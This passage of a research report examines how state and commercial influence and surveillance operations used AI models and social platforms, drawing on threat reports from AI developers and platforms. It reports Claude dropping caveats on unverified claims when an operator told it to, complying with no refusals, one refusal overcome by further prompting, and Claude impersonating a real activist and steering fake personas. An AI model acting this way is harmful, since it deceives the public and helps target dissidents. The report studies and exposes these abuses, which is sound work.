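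Four other accounts belonged to people who used Claude as a sub-editor for the Russian state outlets Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT. One was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, who had Claude turn local news, polling data and opposition politicians' posts into Russian-language articles. This person also spread fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025. The work addressed a real division, since Moldovans are split over whether to align with Russia or the European Union. The polls were source material for the articles, though, and Anthropic doesn't describe anyone using them to choose an audience.

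Anthropic reports no refusals in the state-media case. Claude marked some claims as unverified, but the operator told it to drop the caveats. Anthropic gave the case no Breakout rating. One matching Telegram post had about 2,000 views, and at least one text aired.

In Iran, people working for three state propaganda bodies used Claude to write campaign plans, training manuals, personas and lists of targets. They produced material in six languages and planned for 20. Some of it attacked the Bahá'í, a religious minority that Iran persecutes. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, one of the bodies attributed false claims to Western research institutes. Anthropic put the work in Category Three because channels sympathetic to Iran's Revolutionary Guards had spread it on several platforms, including the Iranian messaging service Eitaa. Much of the audience Anthropic could identify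 was therefore in Iran. Anthropic mentions no refusals in this case either.

The United Arab Emirates was behind the fourth operation, according to Anthropic, which had high confidence in linking it to government officials. A single user ran a campaign to discredit the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, and to protect the Emirates from criticism over the war in Sudan. Claude helped with all of its parts:

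- about 300 fake influencer accounts
- a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one
- testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council that never mentioned the Emirates
- files on 18 members of the European Parliament, and on UN experts who had criticised Emirati conduct

Anthropic reports no refusals and rated the operation Category Three, but couldn't confirm that the testimony or the files had reached anyone.

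Anthropic does not describe an operator asking Claude what divided a foreign public in any of these four cases. The operators already had their themes, and the reused templates in the Central African case suggest that most of the planning was done before anyone used Claude. Three of the campaigns each backed one side in a foreign dispute: between the government and the opposition in the Central African Republic, over Russia in Moldova, and over the Muslim Brotherhood and the war in Sudan. Backing one side can deepen a division, but it differs from the method in OpenAI's "Uncle Spam" case, where the operators argued both for and against tariffs.

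### Surveillance of citizens, exiles and foreigners

Anthropic's surveillance cases contain far more analysis of people than its influence cases do. Breakout ratings don't apply to the surveillance cases because the operators were seeking information rather than trying to reach an audience.

| Operator | People watched | Claude's work | Refusals reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable contractor for Chinese state security | Uyghurs in Syria, Uyghur journalists abroad | Profiled people from chat groups, wrote and translated approaches to possible informants | Covert interrogation, personas on a large scale |
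| Office serving China's religious affairs authorities | Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Presbyterian figures | Wrote dossiers that listed scandals and other means of pressure | None |
| Chinese city police and state security | People with grievances at home, activists abroad | Wrote daily briefings and a manual | A weekly report, though further prompting produced guidance on controlling ten citizens |
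| Probable contractor for Chinese officials | Dissidents, minorities, Taiwanese politicians | Scored 15 to 30 or more articles a day for political sensitivity | None |
| Two Iranian security units | Iranians at home and abroad | Built monitoring tools, analysed 155,216 tweets | Open requests for profiling and propaganda, but not much of the software work |
| Actor linked to Iran | Hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora | Ran automated searches of public sources on an existing list of names | None |
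| Consultant to Mali's intelligence service | Mobile phone users in Mali | Designed software to intercept calls and messages on about 25 million SIM cards | None |

Anthropic observed that nearly all these operators pursued dissident and diaspora communities that their governments had long targeted. Bezhan notes in *Anthropic Disrupts Iran’s Use Of Claude To Spread Propaganda, Spy On Dissidents* that the Iranian operators' targets included ethnic minorities. Repression of this kind often follows a social division, such as the differences in religion and language between Uyghurs or Tibetans and China's majority, but the governments already knew where these divisions lay.

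The Syrian case shows how detailed such profiling can be. The operator had collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude sorted the material and identified people who might be open to recruitment because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned with their cause. The operator focused especially on those with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China, whom the Chinese authorities could threaten. This profiling identified the vulnerabilities of individuals. Dividing a country would require a different kind of analysis, of what large groups resent about each other.

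Claude greatly helped the operator in the Syrian case, who spoke no Arabic but kept up conversations in the Syrian dialect for several days while Claude translated the replies as they arrived. The religious affairs office also gained a lot. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that an operation that had employed many teams of analysts shrank to one office, which used AI to produce thousands of investigations a month. Neither account says how accurate the investigations were.

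Two of the surveillance targets are more closely tied to a foreign country's internal divisions. Taiwan's Presbyterian Church is not a Chinese exile group, and a file on its leaders' scandals could help someone discredit it in Taiwan. The Iran-linked files on Israelis might serve a similar purpose. Anthropic found no sign that anyone used either set of files this way.

### Private firms and an exile group

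The operators who sorted populations most systematically were ones Anthropic could not tie to any government's orders. One was the Turkish company whose platform profiled Malaysian voters by constituency. Anthropic rated the platform Category Two and found that the company had sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

Another was S2T, the apparent Israeli-Singaporean vendor behind the system that sorted social media users in Iran and the Gulf into six groups. Claude received about 25 posts at a time and returned each author's likely group, location and political leaning, with a confidence rating for each guess. The same user had Claude write posts for invented people, some supporting the Iranian government and some opposing it, in four languages. Anthropic thought the vendor might be preparing to operate on both sides of the conflict.

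Of Anthropic's cases, this one comes closest to the full sequence of finding groups, sorting people into them and addressing each side separately. But Anthropic stopped the project at the pilot stage and found no use against real targets. Nobody has identified the customers, who were probably in the Gulf. The fake accounts may also have been meant for entering private chat groups, where an account needs to look like one of the members. An earlier investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories found that S2T advertised this use of fake accounts.

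The third was the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement. People linked to it used Claude to collect posts from over 500 social media channels and to group individuals inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. They also built psychological profiles of dozens of people from 51,944 archived messages. Claude then impersonated a real activist in live Telegram conversations with his contacts, after reading about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style. Anthropic placed the operation in Category Two and could not confirm how much genuine engagement its accounts got. The operation segmented its audience more elaborately than any of the four state-linked influence operations, so the technique doesn't require a government's resources.

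### Claude as the manager of a bot network

Anthropic had already described one influence case in *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025). A commercial "influence-as-a-service" operator ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries, all outside the United States. Each account had a persona with its own political views. Claude wrote replies in the appropriate language, drafted prompts for image generators and assessed the resulting images.

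Claude also chose whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a real user's post. This meant comparing the post's politics with the persona's views and the client's aims, which amounts to stance detection followed by an action. A person could make the same judgements, but making them for more than 100 accounts would take a long time, so Claude mainly saved labour. Anthropic reports no test of how often Claude judged posts correctly.

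The network's accounts approached tens of thousands of real ones, but this figure doesn't show how many people answered. No content went viral, and the operator apparently preferred steady, long-term contact. Many of the personas promoted moderate political views, nearly the opposite of what a campaign to polarize a country would do. Anthropic thought the clients' messages resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns but had not confirmed a link to any government.

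### Google's reports on Gemini

Google's threat intelligence group publishes findings on misuse of Gemini, Google's language model, and on campaigns it finds elsewhere. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) grouped the influence operators Google had caught by country (Iran, China and Russia). *America’s Adversaries Use AI for Malign Influence, But Not to Great Effect* (2025), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, names Iran as the heaviest user and cites Google's conclusion that AI was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be".

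Little had changed a year later. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) found operators from China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia using Gemini for research, writing, coding help and adapting material for local audiences. They produced satire and propaganda, some of it for printed posters. Google had not found any of this content in circulation. The operators may have abandoned it or used it where Google couldn't see it, such as on posters.

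"Research" in these reports could include asking what divides a foreign public, but Google doesn't publish the influence operators' questions. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) says that malicious users, like ordinary users, most often look things up and fix technical problems. The word "research" alone is therefore weak evidence that operators used AI to analyze their audiences.

The clearest link to a social division in Google's reports involves Temp.HEX, a hacking group based in China. It used Gemini and other AI tools to gather details about individuals, including some in Pakistan, and about the structure and operations of separatist organisations in several countries. The purpose was probably espionage, since Temp.HEX breaks into computers and Google saw it pursue similar targets in Pakistan soon afterwards. But separatist movements reflect lasting regional or ethnic divisions,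 so they would also interest a government that wanted to widen one.

By May 2026 operators seemed to be getting better at building their own tools, and more of them were using AI-generated narration on contentious political subjects. Google still saw no breakthrough. Some evidence came from the open internet rather than Gemini's records. In "Operation Overload", a pro-Russian campaign, someone had added false material to the end of genuine news videos, apparently using a clone of the journalist's voice. The campaign had been exploiting news outlets' reputations for years without AI, and this was a new way of doing so.

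Google's September 2026 findings include a group based in Russia, UNC5792, that had experimented with AI models in bots that searched Telegram channels for information of interest to the Russian authorities (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*). This sounds more like intelligence gathering than preparation for propaganda. Iranian operators were using AI to invent personas and draft stories. Google had not seen anyone successfully deploy interactive AI bots in a live influence campaign, although a year and a half earlier Anthropic had described Claude choosing actions for more than 100 accounts. The two findings are compatible if Google meant bots that hold conversations, or if it defined success strictly.

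Google's newest survey, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026), describes threat actors moving from simple prompts to teams of AI agents that work on their own. The survey isn't specific to influence operations, but this shift could soon make the September finding out of date.

### Microsoft and the questions put to Americans

Microsoft's evidence differs because its Threat Analysis Center mainly tracks the campaigns themselves, and so sees the posts but rarely the prompts.

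In April 2024 Microsoft reported that fake accounts linked to the Chinese Communist Party had been asking Americans for their opinions on divisive domestic issues. Microsoft thought the operators were trying to learn which issues divided American voters before that year's presidential election. If so, this is a rare example of a state-linked network trying to identify another country's divisions by asking its residents.

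However, Microsoft inferred the purpose from the posts. Questions also attract replies, which make an account more visible. Asking them requires no machine learning, although software could help sort the answers. An operator who relied on those answers would hear only from people who chose to argue with strangers, and would probably overestimate how divided Americans are.

In a report on the 2024 American election, Microsoft found that Russia, Iran and China had all used generative AI to make content since the previous summer. Klepper reports in *Microsoft: Russia, China increasingly using AI to escalate cyberattacks on the US* that the company counted more than 200 cases of foreign adversaries making fake content with AI in July 2025, more than twice the figure for July 2024. Better detection may explain part of the rise.

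### Which tasks operators gave to AI

Microsoft's count can't be broken down by task, but the other three companies' cases can. The Anthropic figures cover its nine influence cases from 2026, including the five without a confirmed state link.

| Task | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping divisions | No clear case; "Uncle Spam" asked for code that could have helped | One of nine (Malaysia), plus S2T's system | No clear case; Temp.HEX studied separatist groups |
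| Profiling individuals | Several users, mostly to monitor critics | Five of nine, plus most surveillance cases | Temp.HEX |
| Writing | Nearly every influence case | Nine of nine, plus the 2025 service | Operators from four countries |
| Translating | Several cases, including "Peer Review" and the Burke Institute | At least three of nine, plus at least two surveillance cases | The same operators |
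| Running accounts | No clear case | Two of nine, plus the 2025 service | No successful use in a live campaign |

Writing is the most common use in all three companies' reports. Profiling individuals comes next, mostly for surveillance. Mapping a society's divisions is rare, and the two clearest examples came from firms that sold it as a service. Office work is common but falls outside the five tasks. It includes the internal reports in both of OpenAI's October 2026 cases.

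The developers chose which cases to publish, and their choices could distort these counts in either direction. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it had found. Selecting for novelty should overrepresent unusual tasks, such as mapping divisions or running accounts, and underrepresent routine ones. Mapping was still scarce, which suggests that it was uncommon among the users Anthropic caught. Anthropic called its 2025 cases representative of broader patterns, so the two reports can't be compared to find a trend.

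The larger distortion comes from work that no developer sees. Suppose 100 operations all use ChatGPT or Claude for writing, and 30 of them also use a language model to map social divisions. If 24 of those 30 do the mapping with an open-weight model on their own computers, developers that caught every operation would count all 100 cases of writing but only six of the 30 cases of mapping. Nobody knows the real proportions, but the Malian surveillance platform did analyse its data with models installed on site, and it kept working after Anthropic banned the engineer who had designed it.

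The number of cases is a poor measure because companies group activity differently. Anthropic treated three Iranian institutions as one case, while OpenAI gave separate names to related groups of Chinese accounts. Some operators may also be counted twice, since Anthropic found its Kenyan campaign through a tip from OpenAI about a user who had returned after an earlier ban.

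## Platform takedowns and government findings

Platforms have records that AI developers lack, showing which accounts published an operation's posts, who followed them and what the operators paid for advertisements. Their investigators rarely see prompts or plans, so they know more about whom an operation reached than why its operators chose those people. Governments can also draw on secret intelligence, but they publish little of it.

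### How a platform decides to remove a network

A takedown is a platform's removal of a network of accounts for coordinated deception. The decision depends on how the accounts behave, not on what they post. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, the company removes networks whose operators work together under false identities, whether they are foreign or domestic. In TikTok's *Report March 2026* (2026), which the company filed under an EU code on disinformation, TikTok lists three things that its investigators look for:

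1. The accounts coordinate. For example, one organisation runs them, or they use the same devices.
2. They mislead users or TikTok's own systems, perhaps by hiding their location or posing as someone else.
3. They try to manipulate public debate, for instance about an election or a war.

If 40 members of a tenants' union post the same complaint about rents on the same evening, they are coordinating to influence a debate, but TikTok should leave them alone because nobody is lying about who they are. If one office ran 40 accounts under invented names, the accounts would meet all three tests (coordination, intent to influence and deception about identity) even if every post was true. A takedown is therefore good evidence of deception, but it doesn't show that the operators tried to divide anyone.

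Naming the people behind a network is a separate and often harder step. Meta usually reports only "links to individuals" in a country. It traced one network to France and Spain, where it found freelancers who were probably working for Russians. It traced another, which promoted support for Ukraine in ten countries, to a Ukrainian expatriate in Bulgaria. Google often names no country of origin in its bulletins.

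Meta says its methods still work against operations that use AI, because it found this year's networks through behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts. But any network that escaped those methods would be missing from Meta's report. NATO StratCom COE, the centre behind the exercise on farmers' protests, tested platforms' defences by buying fake comments on advertisements and counting how many appeared. Instagram, which Meta owns, let through 3.4 times as many as the researchers expected, while TikTok let through none. Facebook, also owned by Meta, resisted fairly well. Commercial fake comments are cruder than an influence operation, so the test is weak evidence of whether Instagram would miss a careful one.

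Removing accounts often only interrupts an operation. EDMO's *Orban has been defeated but what comes next* (2026) reports that TikTok repeatedly removed accounts from one network during Hungary's 2026 election campaign, and new ones replaced them. Removal can still lower the quality of an operation. After Meta removed an Iranian network that had posed as Americans, the operators came back with hastily made accounts that did little except comment.

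### What the published figures count

Meta has removed hundreds of networks since it began reporting on them in 2017. Russia was the source of 53, Iran of 41 and China of 14. Google's figures suggest a different order. The *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) records that Google removed 1,763 YouTube channels in April and 5,090 in May from a single Chinese network, while most other entries involve fewer than a hundred channels. Meta counts networks and Google counts channels, so neither ranking shows which country has the most influence abroad.

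Counts of fake accounts are even less useful for measuring foreign influence. Meta acted against about 1.8 billion fake accounts on Facebook in the second half of 2025, but most of them were probably used for spam and fraud. In the same period, Meta removed only one coordinated network that targeted European countries.

Follower numbers are a poor guide to audience size. The Iranian network that posed as Americans had about 41,000 Instagram followers, but Meta reported in March 2026 that it got "negligible engagement" from real communities. A second Iranian network, which posted memes attacking Republicans, had about 79,400. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) quotes Meta's description of the second network's reach as "moderate" and its engagement as "meaningful but limited". The operators asked politicians and news outlets to collaborate,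 and none did.

Advertising totals are also hard to interpret. The Burke Institute's operators spent about $6,400 on Facebook and Instagram and ended up with roughly 400 followers, or about $16 per follower. The freelancers in France and Spain spent about $21,400 and had nearly 190,000 followers, or about 11 cents per follower. The freelancers may have chosen their audience better, but advertising may also have been cheaper in the African countries they targeted, or their pages may have been more appealing.

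Meta's advertising system lets buyers target people by place, age and interests. An operator's targeting choices would be the best evidence of audience segmentation, but Meta's case summaries give only the total spent and the currencies. A summary would look the same whether an operator spent $15,000 on reaching everyone in Taiwan or on reaching 5,000 undecided voters. The table shows the most informative details about audiences in Meta's two 2026 reports.

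| Network | Audience | Followers (Facebook, Instagram) | Advertising | Clue to how operators chose or approached people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialog, a Russian state-linked organisation | Armenia, and Armenians in Germany, France and the US | 9,600 and 10,400 | No figure | Addressed a diaspora before an election |
| Dialog and a Russian PR firm | Moldova, the US, Ukraine, several African countries | 8,000 and 900 | No figure | Ran opinion polls |
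| Chinese network | Taiwan | 93,000 on Facebook | $15,000 | Asked for anonymous complaints |
| Iranian network | Mainly Azerbaijan | 23,600 and 77,200 | No figure | Gave each subject, including religion, its own brand |
| Commercial operation in Israel | Eight countries | 32,500 and 248,000 | $100 | Varied its messages by country |
| Pakistani military | Pakistan, through personas from Balochistan | 64,000 and 5,000 | $3,000 | Used AI to identify targets |

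### Polls, complaints and named groups

The Chinese network in Taiwan is the clearest recent case of a foreign operation collecting a society's grievances in order to use them. Its pages, with names such as New Generation Rebellion, claimed to belong to Taiwanese volunteers and invited readers to send in anonymous complaints about public affairs. Meta judged that the network aimed to create discord. This method doesn't require machine learning, and neither do the questions that Microsoft saw Chinese accounts ask Americans. Meta doesn't report how many people wrote in or what the operators did with the complaints.

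Dialog, which Moscow's city government founded in 2019, surveyed people more formally. It and the PR firm invented a research institute, asked Moldovans leading questions, and advertised the results as reliable statistics. In the United States, they placed flattering articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential envoy, on websites that sell coverage, while surveying Americans about whether they viewed him positively. This was a more serious attempt to measure opinion than the post counts that contractors boast about, but people who answer a survey in an advertisement are not a random sample, and the campaign had few followers.

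Pakistan's case is the only one in the two reports where Meta says operators used AI to identify targets, though it doesn't say whether these were individuals, pages or whole communities. The military's public relations wing ran accounts that posed as journalists and activists from Balochistan, a province with a long-running separatist insurgency. The operators also used AI to write in English and Urdu and to make videos of invented reporters. The accounts flattered Baloch culture to promote national unity, so the network targeted an ethnic group in its own country and tried to play down a division.

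Generative AI is much more common than AI targeting. Meta identified it in every network in its August report, though an AI-generated profile photo was enough to count. The commercial operation in Israel made much heavier use of it, with clusters of automated accounts mass-producing comments that fitted each post. That network also came closest to stirring up hostility towards a religious group. It spread anti-Muslim and anti-immigrant messages in France, Britain and Australia, including claims about the "Islamization" of France before the 2026 municipal elections. Meta thinks the operation worked for several clients but doesn't name them, so the case shows what a customer could buy but isn't evidence that a government ordered it.

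Iran's network in Azerbaijan promoted pro-Shia material alongside criticism of the government. Russian operators in Angola, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa amplified grievances against former colonial powers, mostly by sharing real news articles. These grievances are public knowledge that an operator could find in a school history book.

The operators in OpenAI's "Uncle Spam" case argued both sides of one dispute. Neither of Meta's 2026 reports describes a network doing this, but Google's bulletin comes closer. Google removed 27 channels in April that both supported and criticised the Philippine government, and 21 in May that did the same for South Korea's. It gives no origin for either campaign and doesn't say whether the aim was to provoke quarrels. The operators might equally have changed sides or worked for two customers.

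Divisive content is also a poor sign of foreign involvement. In 2023 TikTok reported removing 72 accounts with 94,743 followers that posted about nationalism to "intensify social conflict" in Ireland (The Irish Times, *TikTok discovers ‘covert influence operation’ targeting Ireland*, 2023). But The Boston Globe (2024) found that most of the operations TikTok reported dismantling in early 2024 came from the country they targeted. The largest had over 2 million followers and promoted Ukraine's cause to Ukrainians.

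### Meliorator and the European reports

In July 2024 American, Canadian and Dutch agencies published a joint advisory about Meliorator, software that people working for the Russian state broadcaster RT used to run fake accounts on X. An operator chose a type of persona, and the software filled in a location, political views and a life story. The account then posted, liked and reposted as that persona would. The US Department of Justice identified 968 accounts and seized two domains used to create them.

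Meliorator sorted its own fictional personas by their politics. According to the advisory, it matched the topic and framing of each message to the persona posting it, not to the reader. This could still have roughly segmented the audience, because X users tend to follow people they agree with. If an operator ran a hundred conservative personas and a hundred liberal ones, readers could divide themselves by choosing which to follow, and the operator would not need to analyse them.

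The broadest European count comes from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), which recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025, involving 10,500 websites and social media channels. Ukraine was the main target, followed by France, Moldova and Germany. The service attributed 29% of the incidents to Russia and 6% to China, and named no state for the other 350 or so. It warns that it doesn't monitor all regions or languages and that its sample isn't representative. A rise from one year to the next may therefore only mean that its analysts monitored more.

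The EEAS found AI tools in one in four incidents, while Meta found them in every network. Meta counts a whole network as using AI even if it has only one AI-made profile photo. The EEAS counts incidents, and investigators may not recognise text that a language model wrote. The EEAS figure covers AI used to produce or distribute content, so it doesn't measure how often operators used AI to study an audience.

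The timing of operations suggests that many are planned around elections. The EEAS found that Russia had targeted six countries' elections in 2025, and that methods used in Moldova were reappearing in Armenia before its vote in June 2026. Meta similarly found that Doppelganger stopped for over a month and returned in March 2026 with advertisements about the coming election in Hungary. Operators can find these divisions without AI, since election dates are public and an election already has opposing camps.

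Other European reports deal with how operations hide their origin. The service's 2025 edition mapped networks set up by Russia and China, according to Eunews' *The galaxy of foreign interference operations in Brussels crosshairs* (2025), and introduced an "exposure matrix" that sorts channels by how openly they are tied to a state. France's agency VIGINUM counted 77 operations between August 2023 and March 2025 by Storm-1516, a Russian group that specialises in fake whistleblowers. A June 2025 VIGINUM study, cited by Hanhijärvi, describes how the Russian outlet African Initiative moved from open public diplomacy into covert operations.

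In Moldova, at least 25 TikTok accounts used AI-generated videos to attack President Maia Sandu and call people to protests on 25 March 2026, so it is unusually easy to check whether the posts led to action. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) reports that the protests never took place, though this doesn't show whether anyone believed the videos. Moldovan police treated the accounts as a possible attempt to destabilise the country.

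### AI in the 2024 American election

In September 2024, before the election, US intelligence agencies concluded that generative AI had helped to "improve and accelerate aspects of foreign influence operations" but had not revolutionised them, according to FDD. After the election, FDD reached much the same view of AI's role in it. FDD had also found an Iranian website that used AI and carried political messages for African American voters, a case of a foreign state addressing one racial group by name. It couldn't tell which model had produced the material.

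The most widely seen fakes didn't depend on AI. In late August 2024 Storm-1516 set up a website for an invented San Francisco television station, which on 2 September published an article falsely accusing Kamala Harris of paralysing a girl in a hit-and-run accident. Sikora and Schafer note that the "victim" in the accompanying video was a paid actor and that the X-rays came from medical articles. According to Microsoft, the video was viewed millions of times. China's Spamouflage attacked congressional candidates who had criticised Beijing. Its posts about Barry Moore of Alabama, which often used antisemitic language, drew reactions from some real users. Both operations tried to discredit politicians who were obvious targets from the news.

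### What officials feared and what investigators found in 2026

Before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, said AI tools could help foreign actors plan operations and identify audiences. Bret Schafer, who co-wrote the state-by-state survey, feared that AI agents could run a whole campaign, from reconnaissance to publication. Drozdiak (2026) reported both views in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*. In mid-October she wrote that it wasn't clear whether foreign actors were using ChatGPT or Claude in this way against the midterms.

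Anonymous sources who knew the intelligence said Russian operators were trying to discredit lawmakers who had supported Ukraine. They said China was concentrating on races that mattered to its relations with Washington, and Iran was trying to undermine trust in the electoral system. The sources had no evidence of attempts to interfere with voting equipment or the count. Outsiders can't check these accounts because the sources were anonymous and the analysis wasn't public.

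The best-documented incident came on 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas. A video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of sexual abuse. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account. The analysis company Graphika and other researchers connected the video to Storm-1516, which in 2024 had spread a similar lie about Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice-president.

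The next morning, three AI tools repeated the claim: Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview (the summary above its search results) and Microsoft's Copilot. NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, found this by asking them about the claim. AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention the matter. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* attributes the failure to a "data void". For some hours, nearly everything online about the accusation came from people spreading it, so the chatbots had no rebuttal to find.

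Its author, Jessica Brandt, argues that a chatbot gives a falsehood more authority than a post does. That is plausible, but nobody has published figures on how many voters asked a chatbot the question, and it isn't clear that the operators meant to reach chatbots. Russian actors have deliberately targeted chatbots in other cases. Drozdiak cites a July 2026 study by the research laboratory CASM Technology in which chatbots treated a propaganda group's falsehoods as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries.

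The Talarico case confirmed the fear that a convincing fake could spread quickly, but not the fear that AI would be used to find its audience. The video attacked one candidate in a closely watched race, and public reports about it mention no effort to target particular voters.

### What has become harder to see

In 2024 the intelligence agencies publicly gave their judgment on foreign states' use of AI. By 2026 the Trump administration had dismantled the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Brandt once directed and which had coordinated the agencies' work on foreign influence. The administration argued that the teams were curtailing free speech. Attorney General Pam Bondi, who ordered the task force disbanded in February 2025, said in the order that this would free resources for more pressing work and prevent abuses of prosecutors' powers. Tulsi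 Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, called the centre redundant.

The free-speech argument has some force, because foreign operators often repeat what citizens already say, and an official who reports such posts to a platform may help suppress lawful opinion. The argument is weaker as a reason to stop publishing analysis, since a statement about what Russian operators are doing does not remove anyone's posts. Contact between the federal government and its partners in the states and in industry was also weakening shortly before the midterms, according to sources cited in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

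Meta published threat reports every quarter until May 2025 and now publishes one every half-year (Meta, 2026). In August 2025 it announced a change of format and a delay (Meta, 2025), and the next report, in December, covered two quarters. A network that Meta removes in January may therefore stay unknown to the public until summer, after the election it targeted. Meta still shares technical traces openly and gives vetted researchers access to removed posts.

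TikTok, by contrast, now reports on covert operations every month. The NATO researchers said it was the only platform that responded to their findings and published detailed information about such operations. Google still publishes a quarterly list, but with only a sentence or two on each campaign and no totals for followers, views or advertising.

Courts have also limited what American states can require platforms to disclose. A California law would have made platforms explain how they handle several categories of content, including foreign political interference. After a federal appeals court ruled against those provisions in 2024, TikTok left the categories out of its report to the state covering the second half of 2025.

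The EU still asks companies for regular reports. According to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026), Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok filed theirs in March 2026, the first since the code gained formal standing under the EU's Digital Services Act. X, where both Meliorator and the Talarico video appeared, left the code in 2023. On the form, TikTok entered "N/A" for the number of actions that resulted from companies sharing information with each other.

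## What happened to people exposed to foreign influence operations

Platforms can count an operation's followers, but that doesn't show whether anyone came to think or feel differently. Researchers have studied this most closely for the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind the two rallies in Houston. Its American campaign was busiest from 2015 to 2017, before operators had language models that could write convincing posts, so it is a useful baseline for what a well-funded team could do without them.

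### How the agency sorted Americans

The agency relied mainly on its staff to find out what divided Americans. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019) reports that two employees visited nine states in 2014 to gather information. Others read tens of thousands of online comments to learn how Americans argued about subjects such as taxes, gay rights and guns. By July 2016 more than 80 people worked in the American department. A Texas activist group advised one of them, who was posing as an American, to concentrate on "purple" states, which either party might win.

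Soviet officials knew much of this decades ago. Before the 1984 Olympics in Los Angeles, the KGB, the Soviet security service, mailed forged Ku Klux Klan messages to the Olympic committees of African and Asian countries.

The agency reached particular groups with the same tools as any advertiser. Facebook let buyers target people by "interests" such as "Veterans", "Mexico" or "Malcolm X". In a study for the committee, *The IRA, Social Media and Political Polarization in the United States, 2012-2018*, Howard, Ganesh and colleagues worked out the agency's audiences from 3,233 of its advertisements. They used community detection to group interests that the same advertisements had targeted, then checked the groups by hand. The table shows some of the results, with costs converted from roubles.

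| Audience | Ads | Cost | Times shown | Clicks per 100 showings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American politics and culture | 841 | $11,400 | 13.6 million | 10.4 |
| Conservative politics and culture | 166 | $15,400 | 2.9 million | 8.8 |
| Latin American culture | 143 | $1,800 | 4.7 million | 11.7 |
| LGBT rights and social liberalism | 70 | $5,400 | 1.0 million | 8.4 |
| Muslim American politics and culture | 57 | $3,900 | 0.5 million | 3.3 |
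| No interest chosen | 753 | $13,300 | 4.0 million | 8.6 |

Advertisements that the agency didn't target by interest drew about as many clicks per showing as those it aimed at conservatives. This gives no sign that choosing an audience by hand helped much, though it isn't a clean test, because the advertisements had different content and Facebook's own system may have found receptive viewers. A click on an advertisement for a page about Mexican American culture is also very weak evidence that the reader came to dislike anyone.

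The agency didn't use Facebook's more precise option, Custom Audiences, which lets advertisers upload lists of the people they want to reach. Advertising was a small part of its work. According to the committee, the agency spent about $100,000 on advertisements over two years, and its running costs were about $1.25 million a month. It published about 3,400 advertisements, compared with 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets.

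Readers mostly sorted themselves into groups by choosing which of the themed Facebook pages to follow. In *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency*, the committee's other commissioned study, DiResta, Shaffer and colleagues counted 30 pages for Black Americans with 1.19 million followers, 25 for the right with 1.45 million, and seven for the left with 0.69 million. The pages targeted people by race, party, religion and region, with Blacktivist for Black Americans, Being Patriotic for conservatives, United Muslims of America for Muslims, and Heart of Texas for Texans.

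Most posts built up pride in the group. A page called Army of Jesus, with over 216,000 followers, published mainly devotional messages. On 1 November 2016, a week before the US presidential election, it claimed that Hillary Clinton approved of removing God from the Pledge of Allegiance, then returned to devotional messages the next day.

The Senate Intelligence Committee found that Russia's Internet Research Agency targeted African Americans more than any other group, and over 66% of its Facebook ads contained a term related to race. Howard and colleagues found that the agency urged conservatives to vote for Donald Trump and encouraged Black voters to boycott the election. Accounts posing as liberals and accounts posing as conservatives operated from the same internet address.

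A language model would have saved the agency a lot of reading and writing. It would have helped less with choosing which divisions to exploit, because American newspapers covered all of them.

One employee later described opening a small bottle of champagne the morning after the election to celebrate "the most important result of our work". To find out whether the agency had influenced the result, researchers had to connect its posts with the people who saw them. The data the companies gave the committee wasn't enough for this. DiResta and colleagues complained that it left out users' comments and didn't show how people had come to follow the pages.

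### Who saw the agency's tweets

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, combined a survey with people's Twitter feeds. The polling firm YouGov questioned 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the November election, then asked them afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected all 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed over eight months and searched for those that Twitter had traced to the Internet Research Agency. This measures which posts could have appeared in someone's feed, but the person may not have read them.

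Exposure was wide but very uneven. An estimated 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the agency's tweets. In the study, 1% of people accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans were exposed to about nine times as many of the tweets as Democrats or independents. Most exposures came through retweets by ordinary users.

In the last month of the campaign, the average participant's feed contained about four posts a day from the agency, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The typical (median) participant had none from the agency.

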